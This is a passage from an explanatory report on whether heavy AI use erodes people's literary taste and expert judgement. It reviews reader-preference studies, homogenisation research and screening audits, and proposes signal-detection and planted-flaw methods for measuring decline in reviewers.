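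The trained readers were evidently responding to something they could all see in the text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up, describes what it was. One pair of passages imitated the French author Annie Ernaux writing about a meal with her father in an expensive restaurant. The first passage explained that the narrator felt out of place because of her class. In the second, a confident girl ate yogurt with her father, and the narrator recalled that she "didn't know what yogurt was". Two trained readers preferred the second passage because it left more for the reader to work out. General readers more often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One found the sentences "unbearably long" in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences.

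The trained readers' agreement doesn't prove that they were right. They had studied in similar programmes, and the human passages they preferred were one another's work. One of them later compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" with the effect of the programmes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that different groups of readers consistently value different features of a text, and questioned whether any single standard of good writing exists. General readers may have agreed so little because they came from several such groups.

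Pangram, a detection program, correctly flagged 97% of the passages as AI. Trained readers chose a passage less often the more machine-like Pangram rated it, and clichés explained only about 16% of this link. Some of those readers may have marked a passage down because they guessed that AI wrote it.

### Training a model on one author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a chosen set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. For each author, they trained a separate version of the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. They left the passages that the writers had been asked to imitate out of the training data.

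The trained readers now preferred the AI's passages, choosing them 58% of the time for quality (odds ratio 1.87, 1.16 to 3.02) and 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style. General readers chose them 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. Pangram flagged only 3% of the passages from the fine-tuned AI.

The trained readers seem to have rejected weak passages and then preferred stronger ones, as good judges should. Their agreement with each other about quality rose to a kappa of 0.67 after fine-tuning. It should have fallen if they had relied on the habits of AI prose to reject the first set of passages, because fine-tuning removed those habits and would have left them with little to go on.

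The human passages may not have been hard to beat. The writers earned $75 for each imitation, and one later said they had seen the task partly as paid labour. A 450-word passage is also weak evidence of whether a writer can sustain a plot. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may satisfy trained readers without fine-tuning.

General readers also preferred AI prose in a New York Times quiz published in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) points out that the quiz's short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that Claude selected the human passages, and that not all of them were especially good.

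The gap between trained and general readers matters more to the question of decline than which side won, because it suggests that people with literary training have a taste that others lack and could lose it. If heavy use of AI dulled that taste, trained readers might begin to choose as general readers do. But neither study compared heavy AI users with other readers or tested the same readers over time.

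### Writers who learned that they had chosen AI

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers took part in hour-long interviews for Chakrabarty and Dhillon's follow-up. Beforehand, each received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, another judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

Many were upset. One, who had believed they were better at spotting AI writing, was "pretty horrified". Another had been confident in their imitation of an author they admired, but began to doubt their grasp of language. A third said the study made them feel they would have to run all their students' work through AI checkers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call this an "erosion of aesthetic confidence".

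The interviews were likely to bring out such doubts. The list included only pairs that the AI had won, although trained readers had mostly preferred the human passages in the first round. The interviewer also asked directly whether the discovery had affected the writers' confidence in their ability to judge writing. Writers who had seen all their results, including the many times they had chosen the human passage, might have been less shaken.

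Losing confidence is also different from losing discernment, the ability to tell good writing from bad. Most of these writers had discovered that they could not always tell who wrote a passage, but that is a separate skill from judging its quality. Someone who picks the better of two passages has judged well even if a machine wrote it. Nobody tested the writers' judgement again after the interviews, so there is no evidence that it had changed. Some may have overestimated their ability to spot AI, in which case their new doubts made their view of themselves more accurate.

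Doubt could still do harm later if it led these writers to defer to a machine's opinion or stop defending unusual writing. One writer worried more specifically that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". This is closer to a change in standards, but the writer did not blame AI use, and the task itself may have been the cause, since judges worked through batches of ten short pairs with no surrounding story.

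### Whether language models produce kitsch

Kitsch, such as sentimental songs and garden gnomes, looks like art but is made for easy, wide appeal. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that language models systematically produce it, which would explain why many people enjoy AI writing while others find it hollow. They use the philosopher Tomas Kulka's criteria, under which kitsch appeals to stock emotions that almost everyone shares, presents its subject in a competent, conventional way that people recognise at once, and adds little to what they already felt about it. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, reminds people of Paris but teaches them nothing new about the tower.

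Klinge and colleagues trace these qualities to language models' training. Learning to predict likely words favours conventional phrasing and common themes, and training on people's preferences adds mass appeal. They also argue that a model has no inner life and therefore nothing of its own to express.

The claim about expression is the hardest to test, and readers can judge the writing without settling it. A person with something to say can direct a model, and readers in a blind comparison see only the text. If a lack of intention were enough to make a story kitsch, every AI story would be kitsch by definition, however good it was.

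There is better evidence that AI output is conventional. The Decoder describes a study led by Liwei Jiang in which models from different companies converged on the same ideas for open-ended tasks, sometimes in identical phrases. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that generative systems left to their defaults drift towards the most familiar and recognisable output. But which words are likely depends on the training text. A model trained on one novelist's books tends to produce sentences that novelist might have written, and trained readers preferred the results. Those passages were not conventional in the way AI prose usually is, though they could still be kitsch in Kulka's sense because they borrowed a style somebody else had invented. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the sameness is built into language models or will fade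 as they improve.

The claim about mass appeal fits general readers' preferences, and Klinge and colleagues tested it further. They had GPT-4o summarise the premises of ten winning stories of about 500 words from a fiction competition, then write a new story from each summary alone. In one original, a man called Tom drinks on a park bench and remembers screaming his child's name in a playground. In GPT-4o's version, a man called Sam clutches a whiskey bottle and his dead daughter's toy lion, then feels a flicker of resolve to honour her memory by changing his life.

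In the main study, 101 people chose the definition of kitsch closest to their own and compared the stories without knowing who had written them. The definition made a large difference:

| What the reader meant by kitsch | Readers | Judgements that found the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and take in | 17 | 70.6% |
| Quirky or niche | 27 | 42.2% |
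| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |

The first two definitions match the academic ones, so this gives the argument some support. Readers also enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of judgements. When people who defined kitsch as easy reading thought the AI story was kitschier, they preferred it 80% of the time.

The stories came from one model, and the method may have made them more sentimental. The second version of the park-bench story was based on a GPT-4o summary that called for "heartbreaking guilt and despair", an instruction the human author never had. The readers had no particular literary training, so the test can't show whether experts would have seen the same faults or minded them more.

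Klinge and colleagues expect code and research produced entirely by AI to be conventional too. For research, there is evidence against this: AI has solved open problems in mathematics, and conventional work seldom solves a problem that a field has left open. The argument is stronger for stories, where developers have little to train on except what people like.

If the argument is right about ordinary AI prose, a reader can enjoy a weak draft. Klinge and colleagues therefore warn researchers against using enjoyment as the only measure of artistic value. They did not study how reading a lot of kitsch affects people. Some may come to expect it, while others may tire of it, as Hume thought readers did of florid writing.

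### Whether making things trains judgement

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate argument about what people miss when they stop making things themselves. Its central idea is friction, the resistance a person meets in the work. A designer sketches a layout, sees that it fails, and redraws it. Each failure teaches her something about the problem, and after enough of them she can tell which lines work. When an AI tool gives her a finished layout, she skips the small decisions that would have taught her to judge it.

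The argument assumes that making things trains judgement. This is plausible, and the programmers who learned a new library without AI made more mistakes and understood it better. The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study were also writers, and they judged prose differently from people who were not. But they had probably read more than the general readers too, and they had teachers and enough interest in literature to go to graduate school, so the study can't separate the effect of writing from the effects of these other differences. Some people also become good critics or editors without producing much work of their own.

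It also assumes that working with AI offers no equivalent practice. Saharan and colleagues imagine an enthusiast who disagrees, arguing that a prompt that goes wrong forces people to work out what they want. Their imaginary sceptic replies that this mostly teaches people to manage the system, and that a designer who describes a layout in words isn't thinking in lines and shapes. Both could be right about different users, since a writer who asks for ten openings, rejects them all and can say why gets practice in judgement that a writer who accepts the first one doesn't.

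The paper has no data of its own. It cites an experiment in which people were less creative when they revised an AI draft than when they wrote the text themselves, unless the researchers presented the task as a collaboration. The experiment measured what people produced on one occasion, so it doesn't show that they became worse judges. The paper's argument is mainly about how judgement forms, so it applies more clearly to students than to experienced novelists.

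Robbins and Blundell (2026), in *Losing Our Voice?*, extend the worry to people who already have the skill. They compare expressing oneself with memorising phone numbers, which most people stopped doing once their phones could store them. The comparison is weak for taste, because a writer who uses AI still has to read what it wrote and decide whether to keep it, while someone who stores a number has no more reason to think about it.

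### What frequent users of AI notice

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that frequent users were better than non-users at recognising AI prose. This is some evidence against the idea that reading a lot of AI prose simply dulls people to its faults. The researchers paid people to read non-fiction articles, half of them by AI, and say which were which. Four people who never used AI for writing did little better than chance. They flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about half of the human ones, and were confident in their answers.

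A fifth person, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and they did nearly as well. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of these five frequent users was wrong only once, although they had no training for the task and never learned which answers were correct. They still did well when the researchers had the AI paraphrase its articles or told it to avoid known signs of AI writing.

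Word choice was their most common clue, cited in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words AI overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others suspected any fancy word. They also noticed things closer to quality. About a quarter of their explanations mentioned originality, often because the AI articles were safe and unsurprising, and some mentioned needless explanation or quoted experts who all sounded the same.

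These five people used AI constantly and could still see what was wrong with its prose, which is good evidence that heavy use had not simply dulled their judgement. It is weaker evidence that their taste was intact, because a person can recognise AI writing and not mind it. They may also have been good editors before they used AI.

Their skill also had limits. One of the five took informal language as a sign of a human author and caught only 5 of the 30 articles by a newer model, o1-pro. When frequent users mistook a human article for AI, they often cited words such as "crucial". Exposure to AI prose might therefore teach readers to dislike those words and judge good human writing unfairly.

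People can also notice what a piece of writing lacks and accept it anyway. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who relied heavily on AI to write an essay found the result less creative and much less like their own voice, but were not significantly less satisfied with it. This looks like a shift in their standards, since they apparently noticed the loss. But the trial had only about 70 people, and they may not have cared much about an essay they wrote for a study. Nobody measured how satisfied they were with their writing before they used AI.

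### After the AI is taken away

A few experiments have tested what people write or invent once they no longer have AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students spent a week doing daily creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a household object. Half of them had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Their ideas were better than the other students' while they had it, but no better on the seventh day, when everyone worked without it. The end of this advantage doesn't show that they had lost any ability.

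The ideas of students who had used ChatGPT did remain somewhat more alike. A program scored how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. A month later, the average was 0.39 among these students and 0.33 among the others, although the two groups had been almost equal at the start. Five days of suggestions may have left the ChatGPT users with a shared set of ideas.

Contractor and Reyes, however, had students write essays without AI a week after their experiment. Essays by students who had used AI in the experiment were no more alike than those by other students. Contractor and Reyes suggest that an essay question allows many good answers, while people asked for ideas tend to converge on what the AI proposes.

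de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and found that AI made people's creative work more alike by a small amount. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation. The two researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that it may persist after people stop using AI, but they called this evidence preliminary, and it rests on only a few studies. They also stressed that work can become more alike without anyone becoming less creative.

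Similar ideas are not necessarily worse, and having ideas is a different skill from judging them. A small part of the week-long experiment is the most relevant to taste. After listing their ideas, students picked the one they thought was most creative, and the researchers compared its score with that of the best idea on the student's list. On the seventh day, students who had used ChatGPT chose about as well as those who had not. The average gap was 1.03 points for the ChatGPT users and 0.97 for the others, where 0 would mean always picking their most original idea. That difference is well within chance.

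That experiment directly tested unaided judgement after a period of AI use and found no harm. But the participants were students who had used ChatGPT for five days, and their task was to choose among unusual uses for everyday objects. None of these experiments followed professional writers or editors, and the longest ended after about a month.

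## How to detect a decline in an expert's judgement

To find out whether editors or engineers are losing their judgement, researchers would have to keep testing the same people for much longer than a month. They would also need to tell whether a reviewer who approves more bad work has become worse at spotting it or more willing to accept it. Signal detection theory offers a way to do this. Psychologists have long used it to study people who look for rare things, such as baggage screeners and radiologists.

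### Separating ability from leniency

Suppose a panel of experts picks 50 flawed design documents and 50 sound ones, and an engineer reviews all 100 without knowing which are which. She rejects 40 of the flawed documents and 10 of the sound ones. A year later, with a similar set, she rejects 30 of the flawed ones. She now approves twice as many flawed documents, but we can't tell why without knowing how many of the sound ones she rejects.

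The theory assumes that each document gives her some impression of how faulty it is. Flawed documents give a stronger impression on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so she has to set a threshold and reject any document above it. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion is the position of the threshold. It is zero midway between the averages and positive if she needs more evidence of a fault to reject a document, which makes her more lenient. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check recommendations, points out that a change in either sensitivity or criterion can change accuracy, and that a single accuracy score can't show which one changed.

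Sensitivity and the criterion are both calculated from the rejection rates for flawed and sound documents. The z function converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 20% becomes −0.842. Sensitivity is the z value for flawed documents minus the z value for sound ones. The criterion is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed.

| | Flawed rejected | Sound rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
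|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.842 + 0.842 = 1.68 | 0 |
| A year later, if more lenient | 30 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0.253 + 1.405 = 1.66 | 0.58 |
| A year later, if less able | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.253 + 0.253 = 0.51 | 0 |

An expert who has become more lenient rejects fewer documents, both flawed and sound, but can still tell them apart about as well as before. If she has instead become less able, she has lost most of her ability to tell them apart and rejects many sound documents as well as flawed ones.

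These estimates are rough. With 50 documents of each kind, the fall from 1.68 to 0.51 is too large to be explained by chance, although the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.9. It is less certain that the lenient reviewer's sensitivity was stable, because it could have fallen by about 0.8 without a test of this size detecting it.

The formula also assumes that flawed documents vary as much as sound ones in the impression they give. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) found that this assumption fails for airport screeners. When 31 screeners were told to call bags suspicious more readily, their sensitivity appeared to fall, though the instruction is unlikely to have made them worse at recognising weapons. The paper recommends also calculating a second measure, which gives false alarms half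 the weight. By that measure, the lenient engineer's score would fall from 1.60 to 1.21, and she would seem to have lost a quarter of her ability. Nobody knows which formula suits design documents. Researchers could find out by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict, because those ratings show how much the impressions vary.

Low sensitivity doesn't prove that she has lost a skill, either, unless she had enough time and a reason to try.

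### Unaided tests at intervals

The most direct method is to test experts without AI every six or twelve months. British breast screening has a scheme like this, which began for reasons unrelated to AI. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that everyone who reads breast scans for the programme must take part. Test sets of sixty cases come out twice a year and mix difficult cancers with healthy and benign cases.

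Scores on these tests are somewhat related to performance in real work. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (2019), Chen and colleagues compared the test scores of 447 readers with their actual screening results over three years. Readers who caught many cancers in practice had higher test scores than those who caught few and called back many healthy women.

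People behave differently when they know they are taking a test. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced radiologists could call back as many women as they liked, and they called back between 18.5% and 34%, compared with the usual rate of about 10% for a first screening in Australia. They may have expected more cancers in a test, and they knew that no real patient would have to return. An engineer who knows that half the documents in a test are flawed will probably also be stricter than she is at work. The test can therefore show whether she is able to find flaws, but not how carefully she looks for them in her normal work.

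Repeated tests can also change the people who take them. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists completed a training set with immediate feedback and then took a second test. Their detection of cancers improved by 11.4%, but their ability to clear healthy women fell by 18.5%, and an overall measure of how well they told the two apart fell by 5.4%. The second test used different cases, so it may have been harder. Whatever the cause, measuring only cancer detection would have shown an improvement and missed the other two declines.

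To avoid mistaking a harder test for a decline, researchers can prepare two versions of the test. Half the group takes version A first and version B a year later, and the other half takes them in the opposite order. Researchers also need to keep people from using AI during the tests, which Shen and Tamkin found hard even in a short experiment.

Judgements of documents are also usually harder to check than readings of scans. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but only other experts can say whether a design is over-engineered, and they may disagree or have changed their own standards. The test could use a panel that includes people who rarely use AI, and leave out documents on which the panel is split. These steps would make the scores more reliable, but leaving those documents out would remove some of the hardest cases, in which judgement matters most.

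### Planting flaws in ordinary work

Researchers can learn more about a reviewer's everyday effort by adding work with known flaws to the normal queue. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace this idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed artificial signals for radar operators and factory inspectors in 1964. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that American airports were about to introduce a system that added pictures of guns and other weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

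Many airports now use such a system, called threat image projection. The computer adds a stored image of a weapon to between 1% and 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. European rules require extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% better odds of catching the real item. Planted flaws can therefore measure a skill that carries over outside the test.

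But it took many images to score one person reliably. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and the usual minimum is 0.7. About 100 images per screener were enough to reach that minimum when the images were sufficiently hard. For decisions that affect somebody's job, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A baggage screener sees that many in a few months. An engineer who reviews ten documents a week, with flaws planted in 3% of them, would need more than six years to see 100 flawed ones.

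The airport's average score also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the stored images. As scores approached the maximum, the test became worse at distinguishing good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues also cite a study in which about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Because their own data included missed and detected threats but no usable count of false alarms, they could not tell whether a screener with a high score was better at spotting threats or just flagged more bags. A firm that plants flawed documents should therefore also plant some sound ones, so that it can count false alarms.

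The rate at which flaws are planted can also affect how carefully people review. When targets are rare, people are more reluctant to report one and look at fewer objects before giving up, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Planting many flaws could therefore make a reviewer more careful than usual, which may be good for the firm but hides the carelessness it wanted to measure. The rate should at least stay the same from year to year.

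Researchers have planted errors in AI-drafted text to test whether doctors catch them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors. One reply attributed a child's signs of a dangerous diabetes complication to a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

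This doesn't show that the doctors had declined, because nobody had tested them before they used AI. Experts can miss many errors without using AI. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received papers with nine major errors planted in each, and found only about three on average. If a journal ran the same test today and its reviewers found three, someone who didn't know the earlier result could easily blame AI.

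The choice of flaws affects what the test measures, because noticing a wrong date takes attention, while recognising that a second database is needless takes judgement. The test should also include omissions, which may be particularly hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes. A firm could make a flawed copy of a sound document by adding three unnecessary components or removing the one fact the decision depends on. Some long documents should be sound and some short ones flawed, so that reviewers can't do well by rejecting anything long.

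Reviewers should agree in advance to be tested with planted flaws, and somebody has to remove each one before it reaches a customer. If managers use the results to punish people, reviewers will look for planted flaws and learn to recognise them instead of judging the documents.

### How many cases it takes

The Polish clinics' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A study would need about 822 examinations in each period to have 80% power, the usual target, which means that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The formula is 7.85 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06². In it, 0.716 and 0.776 are the shares of examinations in which the doctor found no adenoma, 0.06 is the difference between the two rates, and 7.85 is a constant that reflects the 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. A slightly more exact formula gives 825.

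The Polish doctors each did about 42 unaided examinations in the three months before AI was introduced. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to complete each of the two periods. Breast screening audits are also slow. *Look how far we have come* notes that cancer appears in only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened in rich countries, so an audit can take several years to collect enough cases to classify a single reader.

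An apparent decline or improvement in one doctor's performance can be due to chance when the number of examinations is fairly small. In Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian study, one experienced doctor found a larger polyp in 36.1% of examinations before AI and 28.5% after it, while another went from 14.3% to 27.7%. Both changes are within the range of chance, even though the first doctor did more than 200 examinations in each period.

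Pooling examinations from several doctors makes a decline easier to detect, although 825 examinations by 20 doctors provide less information than 825 by 825 different doctors. Stable differences between the doctors cancel out if the same people appear in both periods. But some doctors will decline more than others, and extra examinations by the same 20 can't show how a typical doctor outside the group would change, so a study needs more doctors as well as more cases.

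Analysing subgroups separately also requires more examinations. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 examinations per phase for experienced doctors and 688 for inexperienced ones, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula gives 1,376 per phase, so their plan was large enough for all the doctors together but not for each group separately. They later increased the total, and the experienced group ended up with more than 1,000 examinations per phase.

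Larger declines are easier to detect. Detecting a fall from rejecting 80% of flawed documents to rejecting 60% takes only about 80 flawed documents in each period. A yearly test might therefore reveal a large decline in one engineer's judgement, while a slight decline would show up only in a team's combined results.

### Comparison groups and other things that change

Testing people without AI before, during and after a period of AI use can show whether any decline disappears once the AI is removed, which helps to separate reduced effort from a lost skill. The Norwegian study did not run unaided tests in all three phases.

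Because the phases always come in the same order, anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of AI. In Norway, the share of the experienced doctors' patients who came because of symptoms rose from 61.2% before AI to 68.0% after it, while the share who came for routine follow-up fell. These doctors found larger polyps in about half of the follow-up patients and a quarter of those with symptoms. If 10% of all patients moved from the follow-up group to the symptoms group, the detection rate would drop by more than two percentage points without any change in the doctors. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences. A fixed set of test documents avoids the problem because everyone judges the same cases.

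An expert's judgement can change over five years whether or not she uses AI. Her eyesight or memory may get worse with age, or experience may make her better. She may also have a new child, a new manager or twice as much to review. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied 2.9 million readings of breast scans and took account of the time of day, the day of the week and each scan's place in the batch. An employer could record similar details about document reviews, along with each document's length and how many others were waiting.

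A comparison group controls for many of these changes at once, provided its members are of similar age and do similar work under similar pressure. But experts who choose to use AI may be busier or less attached to their craft than those who don't, so it's best to choose at random who uses it. An employer that won't keep AI from anyone for long can choose at random who gets it first, and compare the two groups until everyone has it.

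To study deskilling, researchers have to assign AI to people or whole teams, so that some experts work without it. In the Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, the hospital assigned AI to rooms, which made the patients comparable but left no group of doctors without AI.

### Approval times and override rates

Tests take time, but review software already records how quickly people approve work and how often they change it. Ehsan and colleagues, who studied the radiation oncology teams, suggest using such records as early-warning signals. Possible signals include single-click approvals, approvals without a written reason, a fall in the number of alternative plans and, in software teams, AI-written code that nobody edited before it went into the product. One oncologist tracked their own instant approvals and treated three in a row as the cue for a review without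 AI.

In the researchers' workshops, participants proposed responses to a warning that an expert's judgement may be declining. The system could refuse to complete a plan until a second clinician had written a justification, or two programmers could review the code together without AI. Both the clinical and software groups also proposed monthly exercises without AI. The software group based its proposals on an imagined team whose AI-written tax code passed every test but rounded pennies the wrong way. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tested whether the warning signs predict a decline in judgement.

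The number of documents a reviewer rejects is an especially poor guide. At the start, the engineer in the signal detection example rejected 50 of the 100 documents, 40 flawed and 10 sound. After losing most of her sensitivity, she still rejected 50, now 30 flawed and 20 sound, so her override rate would be unchanged.

An expert's rejection rate can also fall while her judgement stays the same. Suppose a better model reduces the share of flawed drafts from 50% to 20%, and she still rejects 80% of flawed documents and 20% of sound ones. She will now reject 32 in every hundred, down from 50. If the drafts had stayed the same and she had become more lenient, she would reject almost the same number, 34. Faster approvals are also ambiguous, since an expert can recognise a good document quickly.

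Acceptance rates can greatly overstate how much experts rely on AI. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians chose to start from the AI's draft for 58% of the messages they sent, but in most of those replies they kept no more than a tenth of the draft's text.

People can also make a record look good without doing the work it is supposed to measure, by leaving a document open during lunch or changing a comma. An engineer in one of Ehsan and colleagues' workshops warned about new routines of this kind: "The moment it becomes ceremony, we've lost." Records are most useful for deciding whom to test and for finding out whether reviewers have enough time.

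### Old work, cuts and explanations

Another way to look for decline is to compare a person's earlier work with her current work. An editor's employer could collect ten articles she edited before she used AI and ten from this year, remove the dates and ask outside editors to rate them all. This measures the quality of real work and needs no test in advance. This year's articles may have started from better or worse drafts, but giving the outside editors the original drafts as well would let them judge what she changed. She may also have had AI's help with the recent articles, and the outside editors might prefer whatever style is now common.

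A better test for a reviewer is to mix documents she judged years ago with others and ask her to judge each one. If she now approves designs she once sent back, her standard has probably shifted. But she may have good reasons, or may know how a project turned out, so somebody should ask her why before calling the change a decline.

Ranking and cutting tasks come closest to testing taste. An engineer could be given an hour to cut everything the users don't need from a thirty-page design. A panel would then check how much unnecessary material she removed and whether she kept what mattered. If she cuts it well but approved similar documents the week before, she can still see the excess, and the problem is her effort, her standard or her workload. The instruction to cut implies that the document is too long, so the test should include some documents that need no cuts. Otherwise, someone who deletes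 half of everything would score well.

Asking an expert to defend a document tests whether she understands it. Useful questions are about changes, such as which parts she would drop if the tool it describes had only ten users. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does something similar for programmers. When an AI agent changes the code, the system picks out ideas the programmer may not know and asks her to explain them in her own words. She can answer whenever she likes, which avoids interrupting her but also gives her time to ask another AI. The researchers have not yet tested whether the prototype helps people learn.

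A good explanation is weaker evidence of judgement than it seems, because an articulate person can defend a bad design. Someone with good judgement may also be unable to explain it. The neonatal nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe could recognise a sick infant before they could say how, so they would have failed a test that asked them to explain their judgements.

### Why opinions and AI judges are weak evidence

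It is easy to ask experts whether their judgement has declined, but they may be unable to tell. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 75% of the doctors thought the AI drafts were safe to use, according to Medical Economics, although most had just missed each of the planted errors. An expert whose standard has shifted will judge her own work by the new standard and find nothing wrong. Self-reports are still worth collecting, because they can reveal habits such as not considering alternatives, and a worried expert may be right.

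An AI judge could score thousands of decisions, but it may share the preferences of the model that wrote the drafts. If both favour long documents with a table of risks, an engineer who starts to approve such documents will agree with the judge more often, and her decline will look like an improvement. Using a judge from another company gives limited protection, because models from different companies often have similar habits. The judge's standard may also shift. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that AI judges become more or less inclined to reject a recommendation depending on the record of steps that comes with it.

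An AI judge can still help find checkable faults, such as wrong figures. Before relying on it to judge quality, a firm would have to compare its verdicts with those of human experts on documents that look impressive but are poor, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

### A design for a team of engineers or editors

A company with twelve senior engineers could run a useful study over two years. Before expanding its use of AI, it would ask outside experts to assemble about 200 short design documents, half flawed and half sound, and divide them into two sets of equal difficulty. Some of the documents would predate generative AI. The flaws would include unnecessary parts and missing facts, and a document's length would not indicate whether it was flawed.

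Each engineer would judge one set in the first year and the other in the second, without AI, and say how confident she was in each verdict. At fifteen minutes per document, this takes each engineer 25 hours a year. Together, the twelve would judge 600 flawed documents a year, enough to detect a fall in the rejection rate from 80% to about 73%, before allowing for some engineers changing more than others. An editorial team could do the same with short articles.

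A company could test for decline by randomly assigning six engineers to use AI freely and six to keep writing and reviewing one kind of document without it. All twelve would agree to have flawed and sound documents planted in their normal queues at a constant rate, perhaps one in twenty. Twice a year, each would cut a bloated document and choose the better document from each of several pairs. An outside panel would grade the results without knowing who was in which group, and managers would see only the team's combined scores. Six people per group are too few for a firm conclusion, so several companies should run the same test and combine their results.

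If the engineers using AI miss more planted flaws but do as well as ever on the unaided test, they probably still have the skill. The company should then check whether they catch more flaws when they have fewer documents to review. If they reject fewer documents of every kind but still pick the better one from each pair, their standard has probably shifted, and they could go through some of their old rejections together.

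A fall in sensitivity on the unaided test would be more worrying, especially if the other six engineers' sensitivity did not fall. The company could have the affected engineers write their own designs for three months and then test them again. Engineers who had lost skill should improve gradually with practice, while those who had only stopped trying should improve as soon as they had a good reason to try.

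## Whether the decline matters if AI stays available and keeps improving

If the company in that study found that its engineers had clearly become worse at judging designs without AI, it could reasonably ask why this mattered, since they would hardly ever work without AI again. Few employers mind, for example, that many people have forgotten how to do long division.

The argument for concern has four steps, and each one faces a serious objection:

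| Step in the argument | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| Experts still need to check AI's work. | AI may soon check work better than experts do. |
| Experts check well only if they keep their own judgement in practice. | An expert with AI may do better than she ever did alone, and people gave up many skills to earlier technologies at little cost. |
| Heavy use of AI takes that practice away. | Directing and correcting AI may be good practice in itself. |
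| Checking therefore gets worse while more depends on it. | If AI makes fewer mistakes, less may depend on checking. |

Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest version of this argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their claim goes beyond what anyone has shown, and it rests partly on the radiation oncology staff's own reports of "intuition rust".

### Whether experts still need to check

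Where people use AI most, checking its output already takes up much of their work. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. The figure doesn't show how much the engineers added by deciding what to build or by rejecting bad code. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a reason to publicise a high number.

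Scientists report a similar change. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who said AI saved them time overall estimated that it saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). But 46% of them spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output, Codreanu says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

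About 44% of the scientists said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to later stages, such as experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so the survey may overrepresent frequent AI users.

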